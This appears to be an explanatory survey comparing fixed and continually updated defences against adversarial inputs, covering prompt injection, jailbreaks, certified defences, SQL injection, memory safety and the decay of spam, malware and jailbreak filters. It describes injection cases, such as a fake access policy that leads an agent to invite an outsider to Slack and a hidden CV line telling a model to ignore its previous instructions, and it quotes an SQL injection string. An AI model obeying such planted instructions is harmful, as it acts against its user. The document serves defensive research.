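# One-time and perpetual defences against adversarial inputs to deployed machine learning systems

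## What are the two stances, and what does each assume about attackers?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples and tends to work well on inputs that resemble them. Once the public can use the system, some people will send it inputs designed to mislead it. Its operator must either build defences before release and expect them to last, or expect attacks to continue and plan for them for as long as the system runs.

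An *adversarial input* is an input that someone makes in order to get a wrong or forbidden result from a machine learning system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a similarly broad definition, in which an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it. The input doesn't have to look odd or be an altered copy of anything.

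For example, a spammer can try to get past a learned filter by misspelling words the filter associates with spam, or by adding words that are common in ordinary mail. The spammer can only change the message so much, because it still has to sell something.

Most of the research has been on images. An attacker very slightly changes the pixels of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then mislabels it, although a person typically sees no difference. The attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

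The newest case involves AI agents, which are language models with tools for browsing, reading email or running code. Because agents read text that strangers wrote, they are exposed to *prompt injection*, where a third party places instructions in material a model reads so that the model acts against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that worked, a passage disguised as an access policy. It listed inviting an outsider to a Slack workspace as a required step before the user's own request could go ahead. Prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, where the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer has forbidden.

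Both problems affect strong models too. Dziemian (2026), of the security firm Gray Swan, describes a public exercise in *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and succeeded at least once against every model.

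### How to measure an attack

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. If an attacker fails 99 times on a task and succeeds on the hundredth, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by tasks. Anthropic uses another unit in the system card (the safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4.5. It counts successful attacks on its browser extension as a share of the injections each model encountered, because different models take different routes through the same test sites.

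Some defences are detectors, which sort inputs into attacks and harmless ones. A detector's *false negative rate* is the share of attacks it lets through, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that blocks everything has no false negatives. Even a low false positive rate can do serious harm at scale. At a rate of 1%, an email filter that receives a million harmless emails blocks 10,000 of them.

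A *static attack* comes from a fixed collection and stays the same whatever defence it meets. An *adaptive attack* is tailored to the defence, but researchers use the term in two senses. For Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers know how the defence works, change their strategy to counter it, and have plenty of computing power. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the outcome of each attempt and uses it to revise the next. An attack can be adaptive in both senses. In that paper's tests, static attacks rarely succeeded against the defences that looked strongest, but attackers who revised their attempts had success rates of up to 50% against those defences, even without inside knowledge.

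Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's numerical confidence or only its answer. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, so that a defence can't pass a test merely because the attacker doesn't know how it works.

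### The strongest case for each stance

A *one-time defence* is one that its developer fixes before release and expects to keep attacks out without later change. It could be a filter or a model trained to withstand attacks, but the strongest version is a mathematical guarantee. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had watched researchers propose defences and others break them, and in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) they asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack within a stated class, instead of testing against particular attacks. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with an error rate of 4.2% on ordinary images, and proved that no attacker who changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push the error rate above 35%. The proof covers white-box attackers and attacks that nobody has thought of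 yet, so long as the attacker stays within that pixel limit.

The stance depends on that last condition. It assumes that the developer can specify in advance what attackers can do, and that real attackers will stay within that specification.

A *perpetual defence* starts from the assumption that new attacks will arrive for as long as the system runs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, makes the most sweeping argument for it: he calls any fixed model a "sitting duck". His example needs no clever alterations at all. The attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, and then submits that same example over and over. Against a classifier with an error rate of 2%, the first mistake turns up after 50 tries on average. An attacker with 10,000 submissions has 9,950 left, and all of them succeed, which makes an overall error rate of 99.5%. In general, with an ordinary error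 rate r and m submissions, the error rate under attack is

(m − 1/r) / m,

and this approaches 100% as m grows. To hold it to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the developer would need a classifier that errs about once in 10,000 ordinary inputs. Adding randomness to a fixed model helps only somewhat, because the attacker can look for an input on which the model is wrong more often than right and repeat that one.

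Goodfellow then shows that a very crude changing defence does better: the model remembers every input and refuses to answer repeats. Repeating a successful input no longer helps the attacker, and the error rate under attack falls back to r or less. He does not propose this as a practical defence. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and one who has a copy of the model can collect thousands of different inputs that it gets wrong in advance. The defence would also refuse many honest users who happened to send the same input. Goodfellow presents no experiments, and he doubts that a changing model would be enough by itself. The argument is also weaker for targeted attacks, which need the model to give a particular wrong label, so with k possible labels the useful error rate is very roughly r/k.

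Still, the argument does apply to certified models, as Goodfellow points out. The digit-reading network misreads 4.2% of ordinary images, so an attacker who is free to choose the image needs about 24 tries on average to find a misread one, and can then send it unaltered forever. The certificate remains true, but it limits the average error over images drawn at random, and this attacker chooses the image. The disagreement between the two stances is thus partly about who picks the starting input. A certificate gives the developer most of the information that matters when attackers must work with whatever input chance gives them, but attackers who can pick their input can look for any remaining error and reuse it.

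### Two questions that people run together

A developer can accept that attacks will never stop and still reject the claim that the defence must keep changing forever. People arguing about the two stances often treat these as one claim.

Researchers who certify a defence can accept that attacks will keep arriving forever, but they claim that the defence will not need to change in response. An *updating defence*, which its operators change after release in response to new attacks, assumes both that attacks will keep arriving and that the defence will need to change. *Containment* also assumes that attacks will keep arriving, but mostly does not assume that the defence will need to change. It limits what an attack can do once it has misled the model, for instance by giving an agent that reads strangers' email no way to send files out. A new wording of the attack gives no reason to change that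 limit, although a new tool for the agent might. Like a one-time defence, containment is meant to last, but its designer expects the model to be fooled sometimes.

A system may also need changes when nobody is attacking it, because the inputs it receives change over time. This change is called *drift*. For example, customers adopt new slang and banks redesign their emails, so a filter trained on last year's mail gets worse. A falling success rate alone therefore does not prove that attackers have adapted.

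### The choice as a game

Researchers often describe attack and defence as a game in which the order of moves matters a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues ask who goes first and whether the players repeat the game. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender has a large advantage because it can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the defender commits first, the model has to withstand any attack that could follow. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what researchers assume attackers know, treats the order of play as key to a practical understanding of the problem.

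Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe two such games, which match the two stances fairly closely. In the *single attack game*, the defender knows what kind of alteration the attacker can make and chooses a training method accordingly. The attacker chooses how to search for harmful alterations. The defender trains and releases one model, and the attacker then attacks it. The defender wins if the error rate stays under one limit on attacked inputs and under another on ordinary inputs.

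In symbols, let T(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that the attacker may use. Let M be the released model, and let P(x, y, M) be the version that the attacker picks from T(x) when the right answer is y. The loss ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender wins if, with high probability,

average of ℓ(M(P(x, y, M)), y) ≤ δ_r, and average of ℓ(M(x), y) ≤ δ_c,

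where both averages run over the inputs that the system normally receives. Time appears nowhere in these rules. If someone discovers a different kind of alteration a year later and the error rate shoots up, the defender has lost, and can only start again with another method.

Dai and colleagues think this leaves out most of what a company would care about, such as how fast it can recover. They propose a goal called *adversarial resilience*, which assumes that the attacker learns new kinds of attack over time. Let K(t) be the set of kinds of attack that the attacker knows at time t. The attacker forgets nothing, so K(t) only grows. The defender may also change the model, and M(t) is the version in use at time t. Suppose a new kind of attack appears at time t′, and let L be the error rate over a set of attacks. A resilient defence then has to meet four requirements. The last column gives invented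 figures for a spam filter.

| Requirement | In symbols | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks still fail | L(M(t′), K(t)) ≤ δ_k for t < t′ | At most 2% of messages using old tricks get through |
| A new attack does limited damage at first | L(M(t′), K(t′)) ≤ δ_u, where δ_u ≥ δ_k | At most 30% get through once the new trick appears |
| The defence recovers quickly | L(M(t′ + Δt), K(t′)) ≤ δ_k | Back to 2% within three days |
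| Ordinary inputs keep working | average of ℓ(M(t)(x), y) ≤ δ_c at all times | At most 0.1% of ordinary mail misfiled |

L can be the average result over the known attacks or the result of the worst one. Dai and colleagues consider the worst case more realistic for security, because an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it.

The recovery time Δt caps the *exposure window*, the time from the first use of a new attack to the release of a working repair. Dai and colleagues also offer an easier version of the problem, *continual adaptive robustness*, in which the defender has a separate, growing set of known attacks and Δt starts only when the defender learns of a new attack. This version avoids some hard problems, such as learning from live inputs that lack correct labels and that attackers may have planted to corrupt the update. But a defence can meet this easier standard even if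 an undiscovered attack keeps succeeding at the looser rate δ_u indefinitely.

Even under the looser limit, a defence that updates must withstand, to some degree, attacks it has never met, so the perpetual stance still requires the work that the one-time stance recommends. That work is far from finished for image classifiers. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best defence kept an accuracy of only 3.3% against the worst attack. Starting from that accuracy, δ_u would have to be about 97%, and the defence's success would depend almost entirely on how quickly it recovered.

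Neither game has a place for containment. Both count how often the model is wrong, and containment tries to make a wrong answer cheap.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Attackers rarely stop after one try. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

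1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. Reducing p tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and how much this helps the defender depends on how easily the attacker can make more attempts.

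In published tests, attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the independence formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten and about 99% for a hundred. In Anthropic's own tests of the same model operating a computer, without extra safeguards or extended reasoning, the rate rose from 0.71% for one attempt to 28.6% for 200, against a predicted 76%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against a predicted 38%.

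The most likely reason is that p differs between targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that for any single jailbreak prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average failure rate across many prompts falls much more slowly because a few prompts almost never work. In an invented example, no attack can break 90 out of 100 tasks, and each attempt on the other 10 has a one in ten chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has broken practically all of the 10 weak ones, so the success rate is about 10%, rather than the 63% the formula gives if every task has a 1% success rate. Real targets can vary just as sharply. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted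 coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface.

Learning, by contrast, makes p rise with n, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which the attacker gains information from every failure while the defence stays the same. In its jailbreak tests, a guard that had cut the success rate of a fixed attack to nearly zero failed in roughly one in three episodes once the attacker could adapt.

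Defenders can reduce n by limiting queries, blocking accounts or penalising failed attempts. Goodfellow compares two attackers. One wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door, and risks arrest with every failed attempt. The other wants to get a fabricated image past a website's detector, and can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets through. An error rate low enough to deter the intruder might have little effect on the forger. The risk of arrest protects the door only if the software is kept secret, however. An intruder who can buy the same system can test glasses at home, where the guard can't see the failures, and go to the door once a pair works.

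A long run of failed attacks is hard to interpret. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails trying to make it leak a secret, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent and equally good, a true success rate above 0.05% would very probably have produced at least one leak. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail.

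## What has ordinary software security ended once and for all, and what does it keep repairing?

Ordinary software faced hostile inputs long before learned models did, and its developers have tried both one-time and perpetual defences on a large scale. They can now rule out a few kinds of attack almost completely in the code they write, but they repair most other flaws one at a time, after someone finds them.

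Security researchers distinguish a *vulnerability*, which is one flaw in one product, from a *weakness*, which is the kind of mistake behind it. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues vulnerabilities in CVE and weaknesses in CWE. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) explains that a vulnerability record shows where a problem has appeared, and weakness information helps explain what allowed it. A patch removes one vulnerability, while removing the weakness also removes flaws of the same kind that nobody has found yet.

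Software makers still have a very long list of flaws to repair one by one. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) counts more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by 18 September. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, thinks software makers could have avoided many of these flaws. In CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, 41.5% of the entries belong to types that have been on MITRE's list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). Three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as "unforgivable" under MITRE's 2007 standard, which covers well-documented mistakes that have an obvious line of attack and are trivial to exploit. CISA blames the culture of software companies more than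 technical difficulty.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database, and many query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website lets readers look up their loans by surname. The program contains a half-written query and pastes in whatever the visitor types. For a visitor called Smith, the result is

`SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the surname starts and stops. A visitor called O'Brien breaks the query by accident, because the database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark, can't make sense of the remaining letters, and returns an error. Another visitor can close the quotation early on purpose and add a condition. Typing `x' OR 'a'='a` produces

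`SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The condition after OR is true of every row in the table, so the website shows everybody's loans. The programmer expected a surname, but part of what the visitor typed became part of the command. With more elaborate text, an attacker can extract or change a whole database, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

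One could try to filter out suspicious text, but a filter that blocks apostrophes also blocks O'Brien, and a more lenient one has to anticipate every trick. A *parameterised query* avoids the problem. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it:

`SELECT title FROM loans WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the query at this point, before it receives anything from the visitor. The visitor's text then arrives separately, as a value to compare with the surnames on file, so a search for O'Brien returns his loans. If someone types the attack, the database looks for a reader whose surname is exactly those twelve characters and finds nobody.

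This procedure doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't defeat it, and the defence doesn't need to change however long people keep attempting SQL injection. But the gap can hold only a value, not the name of a table or column, so a website that lets visitors choose which column to sort by has to check the choice against a fixed list. The procedure also protects only the queries that use it, so a programmer who pastes a visitor's text straight into a query on a single page makes injection possible again.

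Plenty of programmers evidently still write code that allows SQL injection. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of the list, ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000, in a dataset of 39,080 vulnerabilities, though records of most kinds rose that year and MITRE also changed its method of counting. David C writes that websites now rarely have the flaw. He and MITRE could both be right, because MITRE ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are among published vulnerabilities, not by how many websites have them. The flaw still occurs in widely used software. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, lists an SQL injection flaw in WordPress Core, which runs a large share of the world's websites, among those that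 attackers exploited in 2026.

### Memory-safe languages

C and C++ leave most memory management to the programmer. If a program reserves room for 100 characters and then copies in 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever is stored next to them, and an attacker who chooses those 20 can sometimes take control of the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents this in ordinary code. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects many dangerous operations, and checks in the running program stop others before they do damage.

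Google has been writing more and more of Android in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws multiplied.

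Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older figures for C and C++. One flaw is little evidence for an estimate, but if such flaws occur at random, a count of one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines (the top of a 95% interval), still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and all the figures are Google's own. These limitations are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

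The one flaw was in a library for reading images, and Google caught it before release. The mistake was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Even if the flaw had reached users, the overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control, because Android's memory allocator puts guard pages around large blocks of memory. Google had kept this containment in place even though Rust's protection almost never fails.

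Rewriting a large C or C++ program can take years and a lot of money, as Help Net Security points out, so Google concentrates on new code. This has taken less work than one might expect, since Google's programmers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. But they were still adding C++ to Android in 2025. If the old code remains and some new code is still in C++, the fall from 223 flaws to fewer than 50 suggests that the old code has also become safer, presumably because people keep finding and repairing its flaws.

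### Does patching use up the supply of flaws?

Whether repairs work in this way is an old dispute. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), doubted that they did much good. Suppose a well-meaning researcher discovers a flaw. If she reports it and the maker publishes a repair, attackers learn of the flaw too, and they go after everyone who is slow to install the repair. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker discovers the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, with cost C_priv, and then the public wave as well. With p as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected damage only if

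p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

As an invented example, if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80%. Rescorla argues that p can't exceed the share of the software's flaws that anyone will ever find. If the software has an enormous number of flaws, that share is tiny, and most repairs remove flaws that attackers would never have found.

So a lot depends on how big the supply is. If it is finite and repairs drain it, discoveries should slow down over time. Rescorla uses a standard model from reliability engineering, in which the expected rate of discovery at time t is

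N × b × e^(−bt),

where N is the total number of flaws at the start and b measures how quickly people find them. He compared models of this sort with vulnerability records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods. He had no convincing evidence of a decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He did see one for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could have explained it.

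Failing to detect a decline in rough data does not show that there is none. Rescorla also assumes that researchers and attackers find flaws in random order. If they use the same tools and look in the same places, they will often find the same flaws, and p will be higher than his method suggests. He concedes that this assumption works against the case for finding flaws, although he tried to make most of his other assumptions favour it.

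Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied this question in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each was introduced. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the earliest in the study. Tracking these old flaws separately matters because flaws introduced with new code would otherwise hide any decline in the old ones.

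The old flaws did become rarer. By the paper's count, people found 55 of the 87 in the first three and a half years and 32 in the next four. Ozment and Schechter call the statistical evidence for the decline strong, but it was slow. Half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began. At the end of the study, at least 61% of the lines of code were unchanged from version 2.3, so the old code may still have been the main influence on the whole system's security.

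The main difficulty with the OpenBSD study was that it couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports can dwindle because flaws are running out or because researchers have lost interest. The study also counted some bundles of repairs from outside suppliers as a single vulnerability, which could exaggerate the decline, and it didn't measure severity. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful, so other software may not show the same result. Still, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*. They found that both became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

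Patching thus seems to remove flaws from old code slowly while new code adds more. In Ozment and Schechter's data, 53 of the 140 flaws were introduced after the study began. The effort spent looking for flaws has since become harder to measure, because AI models now search for them too. SC Media names Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the reasons for the rise in reports, so the record number of CVEs in 2026 is poor evidence that software has become less secure.

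### What it takes to end a class of attack

The successes with SQL injection and memory errors suggest three conditions for ending a class of attack:

1. Someone can state exactly what must never happen.
2. A component that does not guess enforces that rule every time.
3. The owners of old systems move them over to the new method.

The database prevents SQL injection by enforcing the rule that a visitor's text must never change the structure of a query. The compiler and runtime checks prevent memory errors by enforcing the rule that a program must never touch memory it has not reserved, though not in unsafe blocks. In both cases, most of the remaining trouble comes from code that has not been migrated to use these protections.

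Exact rules are hard to write for learned models. People train a model to recognise cats because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Raghunathan and colleagues' certificate does set an exact limit on pixel changes, but an attacker can stay within it by sending an unaltered image that the network misclassifies. An exact rule against jailbreaks is even harder to write, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug overdose.

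For prompt injection, it is much easier to write an exact rule about actions than about text. A rule about actions could forbid an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending files to anyone. A rule that text from third parties must never act as an instruction fails when a user asks an agent to install a program by following the guide on a web page, or to deal with whatever the landlord's latest email asks for. In these cases the user wants the agent to follow the stranger's text, but only as far as the user would have approved.

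Whether a rule can be enforced without guesswork also depends on whether it governs the model's answers or its actions. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so training can make a bad continuation very unlikely but not impossible. A filter that is itself a learned model has the same defect. Ordinary access controls, which sit outside the model, don't rely on guesswork, and neither do certificates.

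The one advantage AI developers may have is in moving old systems over. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all its users at once, whereas every library with a vulnerable website has to rewrite its own queries. This doesn't help with models that people have downloaded and run themselves, and it helps little with access controls, because those belong to the many separate applications built around the model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites had built the flaw in, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. David C worries that developers could bring on a similar wave of breaches if they put language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

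Developers who can't end a class of attack can still hope to patch individual flaws until none remain. The prospects look worse for language models than for OpenBSD, because an operating system has a fixed number of lines that can contain flaws, while the number of possible messages to a language model is practically unlimited. David C notes that attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways to get past a list of blocked phrases. Blocking one successful prompt is like one of the repairs that Rescorla thought pointless. Retraining a model on that prompt could do more if the model also learns to resist similar prompts.

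### Is prompt injection another SQL injection?

Many security professionals assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection, and David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. In his example, a recruitment system asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This looks like SQL injection because data is treated as a command.

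David C argues that SQL injection can be stopped because a database treats instructions and data differently. The engine carries out instructions, while data is what it stores or uses in a query, so a parameterised query can enforce the boundary between them. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritise instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks, but he argues that all of these impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection the way they can stop SQL injection.

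He prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". So he advises developers to limit what the system can do with safeguards that don't involve the model. He likes the simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need to refine an attack before it works. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

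One can accept everything David C says about the model and still defend the comparison with SQL injection. Programmers fixed SQL injection by changing how text reached the database, so that nothing in the text could change the query and the database did not have to recognise malicious input. An agent's designer can attempt the same thing by settling which actions the agent will take before it reads any untrusted text, and letting that text supply only the values those actions use. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is an attempt to meet the conditions above for agents in roughly this way. David C recommends that work, so the disagreement is less about what to build than about whether the result counts as a fix.

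This reply seems right for actions, but it doesn't work for judgements. With strict enough controls, the hidden line in the CV can't make the recruitment system send an email or delete a rival's application, but it can still raise the candidate's score, because the system is meant to base the score on the CV. Parameterised queries similarly don't stop a visitor from typing a false surname. But a false surname in a database is only a wrong entry, while a sentence in a CV can change how the model reads the rest of the page. Researchers could build models that receive data through a separate channel, which would give the model a reliable label for each passage, but how the model used the label would still depend on its training.

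## How quickly does a filter that is never updated go stale?

When nobody can write an exact rule, developers usually train a filter on examples of attacks and ordinary inputs, and hope later attacks will resemble earlier ones. Researchers can measure how long a filter keeps working by training it on old data and testing it on newer data. The longest experience is with spam and malware, whose authors have spent more than twenty years making money by getting past learned filters.

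### Spam filtering as a game

Learned spam filters worked well until spammers began disguising their messages. Developers changed the filters to catch the disguises, and spammers came up with new disguises. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to automate the defender's side of this cycle by treating it as a game.

The filter in their game uses naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for spam. It gives each word a score,

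ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail) ],

which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can calculate the cheapest way to get under it. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold, and each innocent word that the spammer adds takes off 1.5 points. Four words are enough. The spammer makes the change only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth.

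Dalvi and colleagues then give the filter a reply. For each message x′ that arrives, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have sent in the form x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

A message that sits just under the threshold, padded with exactly the words a spammer would choose, now looks suspicious.

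They tested this on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The plain filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the plain filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no ordinary messages. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

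These results depend on the generous assumptions that the filter and the spammer know each other's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to anticipate anything. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never stabilised. The innocent words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues expected that filters facing real adversaries would always need regular human intervention.

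### Malware detectors and the order of time

By 2018, some published detectors for Android malware had near-perfect scores of up to 0.99. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such scores were too high because of how researchers ran the tests. They usually shuffled all the apps, divided them into ten parts, trained the detector on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this for each part. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, the detector is trained on some apps from 2016 and then tested on some from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, the training set will probably contain a relative of almost any malicious app in the test set. A detector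 in real use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and used them to test two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. When they split the apps into training and test sets without regard to date, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

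They proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising new Android functions, which tell it only that an app is recent.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

A high share of malware in the test set can hide nearly all of a filter's decay. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps, it scored 0.30 if 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 if 90% were. It caught the same proportion of the malware both times, but the second test contained few harmless apps for it to flag by mistake. Researchers still run tests with unrealistic dates or proportions, and a 2026 review, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity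 in Enterprise Environments*, considers a large fraction of published detection results invalid for this reason.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, extended the record to 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and never updated them. Using features taken from the apps' files, the detectors had average F1 scores (out of 100) of 89 to 92 on apps from 2014, 39 to 44 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 28 to 36 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Most of the loss came within four years of training. Scores varied widely from year to year, and one detector that combined three kinds of features did better on apps from 2018 onwards than on those from 2016 and 2017.

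Harmless apps changed more than malware over this period, so much of the decay probably came from ordinary programmers using new tools rather than criminals trying to avoid detection. Updating helped a lot but did not stop the decline. A detector retrained every month with 400 newly labelled apps scored 96 on apps from 2014, 87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 71 on those from later years.

These numbers are only a rough guide to the rate of decay. Kamol and colleagues took their labels from antivirus products, discarded apps on which too few products agreed, and used a larger share of malware than many real systems see. Results also depend on the dataset. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences in performance over the same period between two widely used collections of Android apps. Some detectors also last longer. In *Moirae* (2026),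 which compares a new detector with older ones, one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 and 62% accurate on apps from 2021.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on a filter that screens prompts before they reach a language model. Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a public chatbot.

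People had posted about 900 of the jailbreaks online, mostly on forums. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to come from the templates with the most votes or from those gaining votes fastest. They then added a harmful request to each template.

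At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a small language model trained on the first month and never updated had a false negative rate that rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed by this model and by a version retrained every week.

| Detector | False positive rate 0.1%: whole period | False positive rate 0.1%: last month | False positive rate 1%: whole period | False positive rate 1%: last month |
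|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 4.2% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The fixed detector's average had a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the gain from retraining is clear at the 0.1% rate but could be small at the 1% rate.

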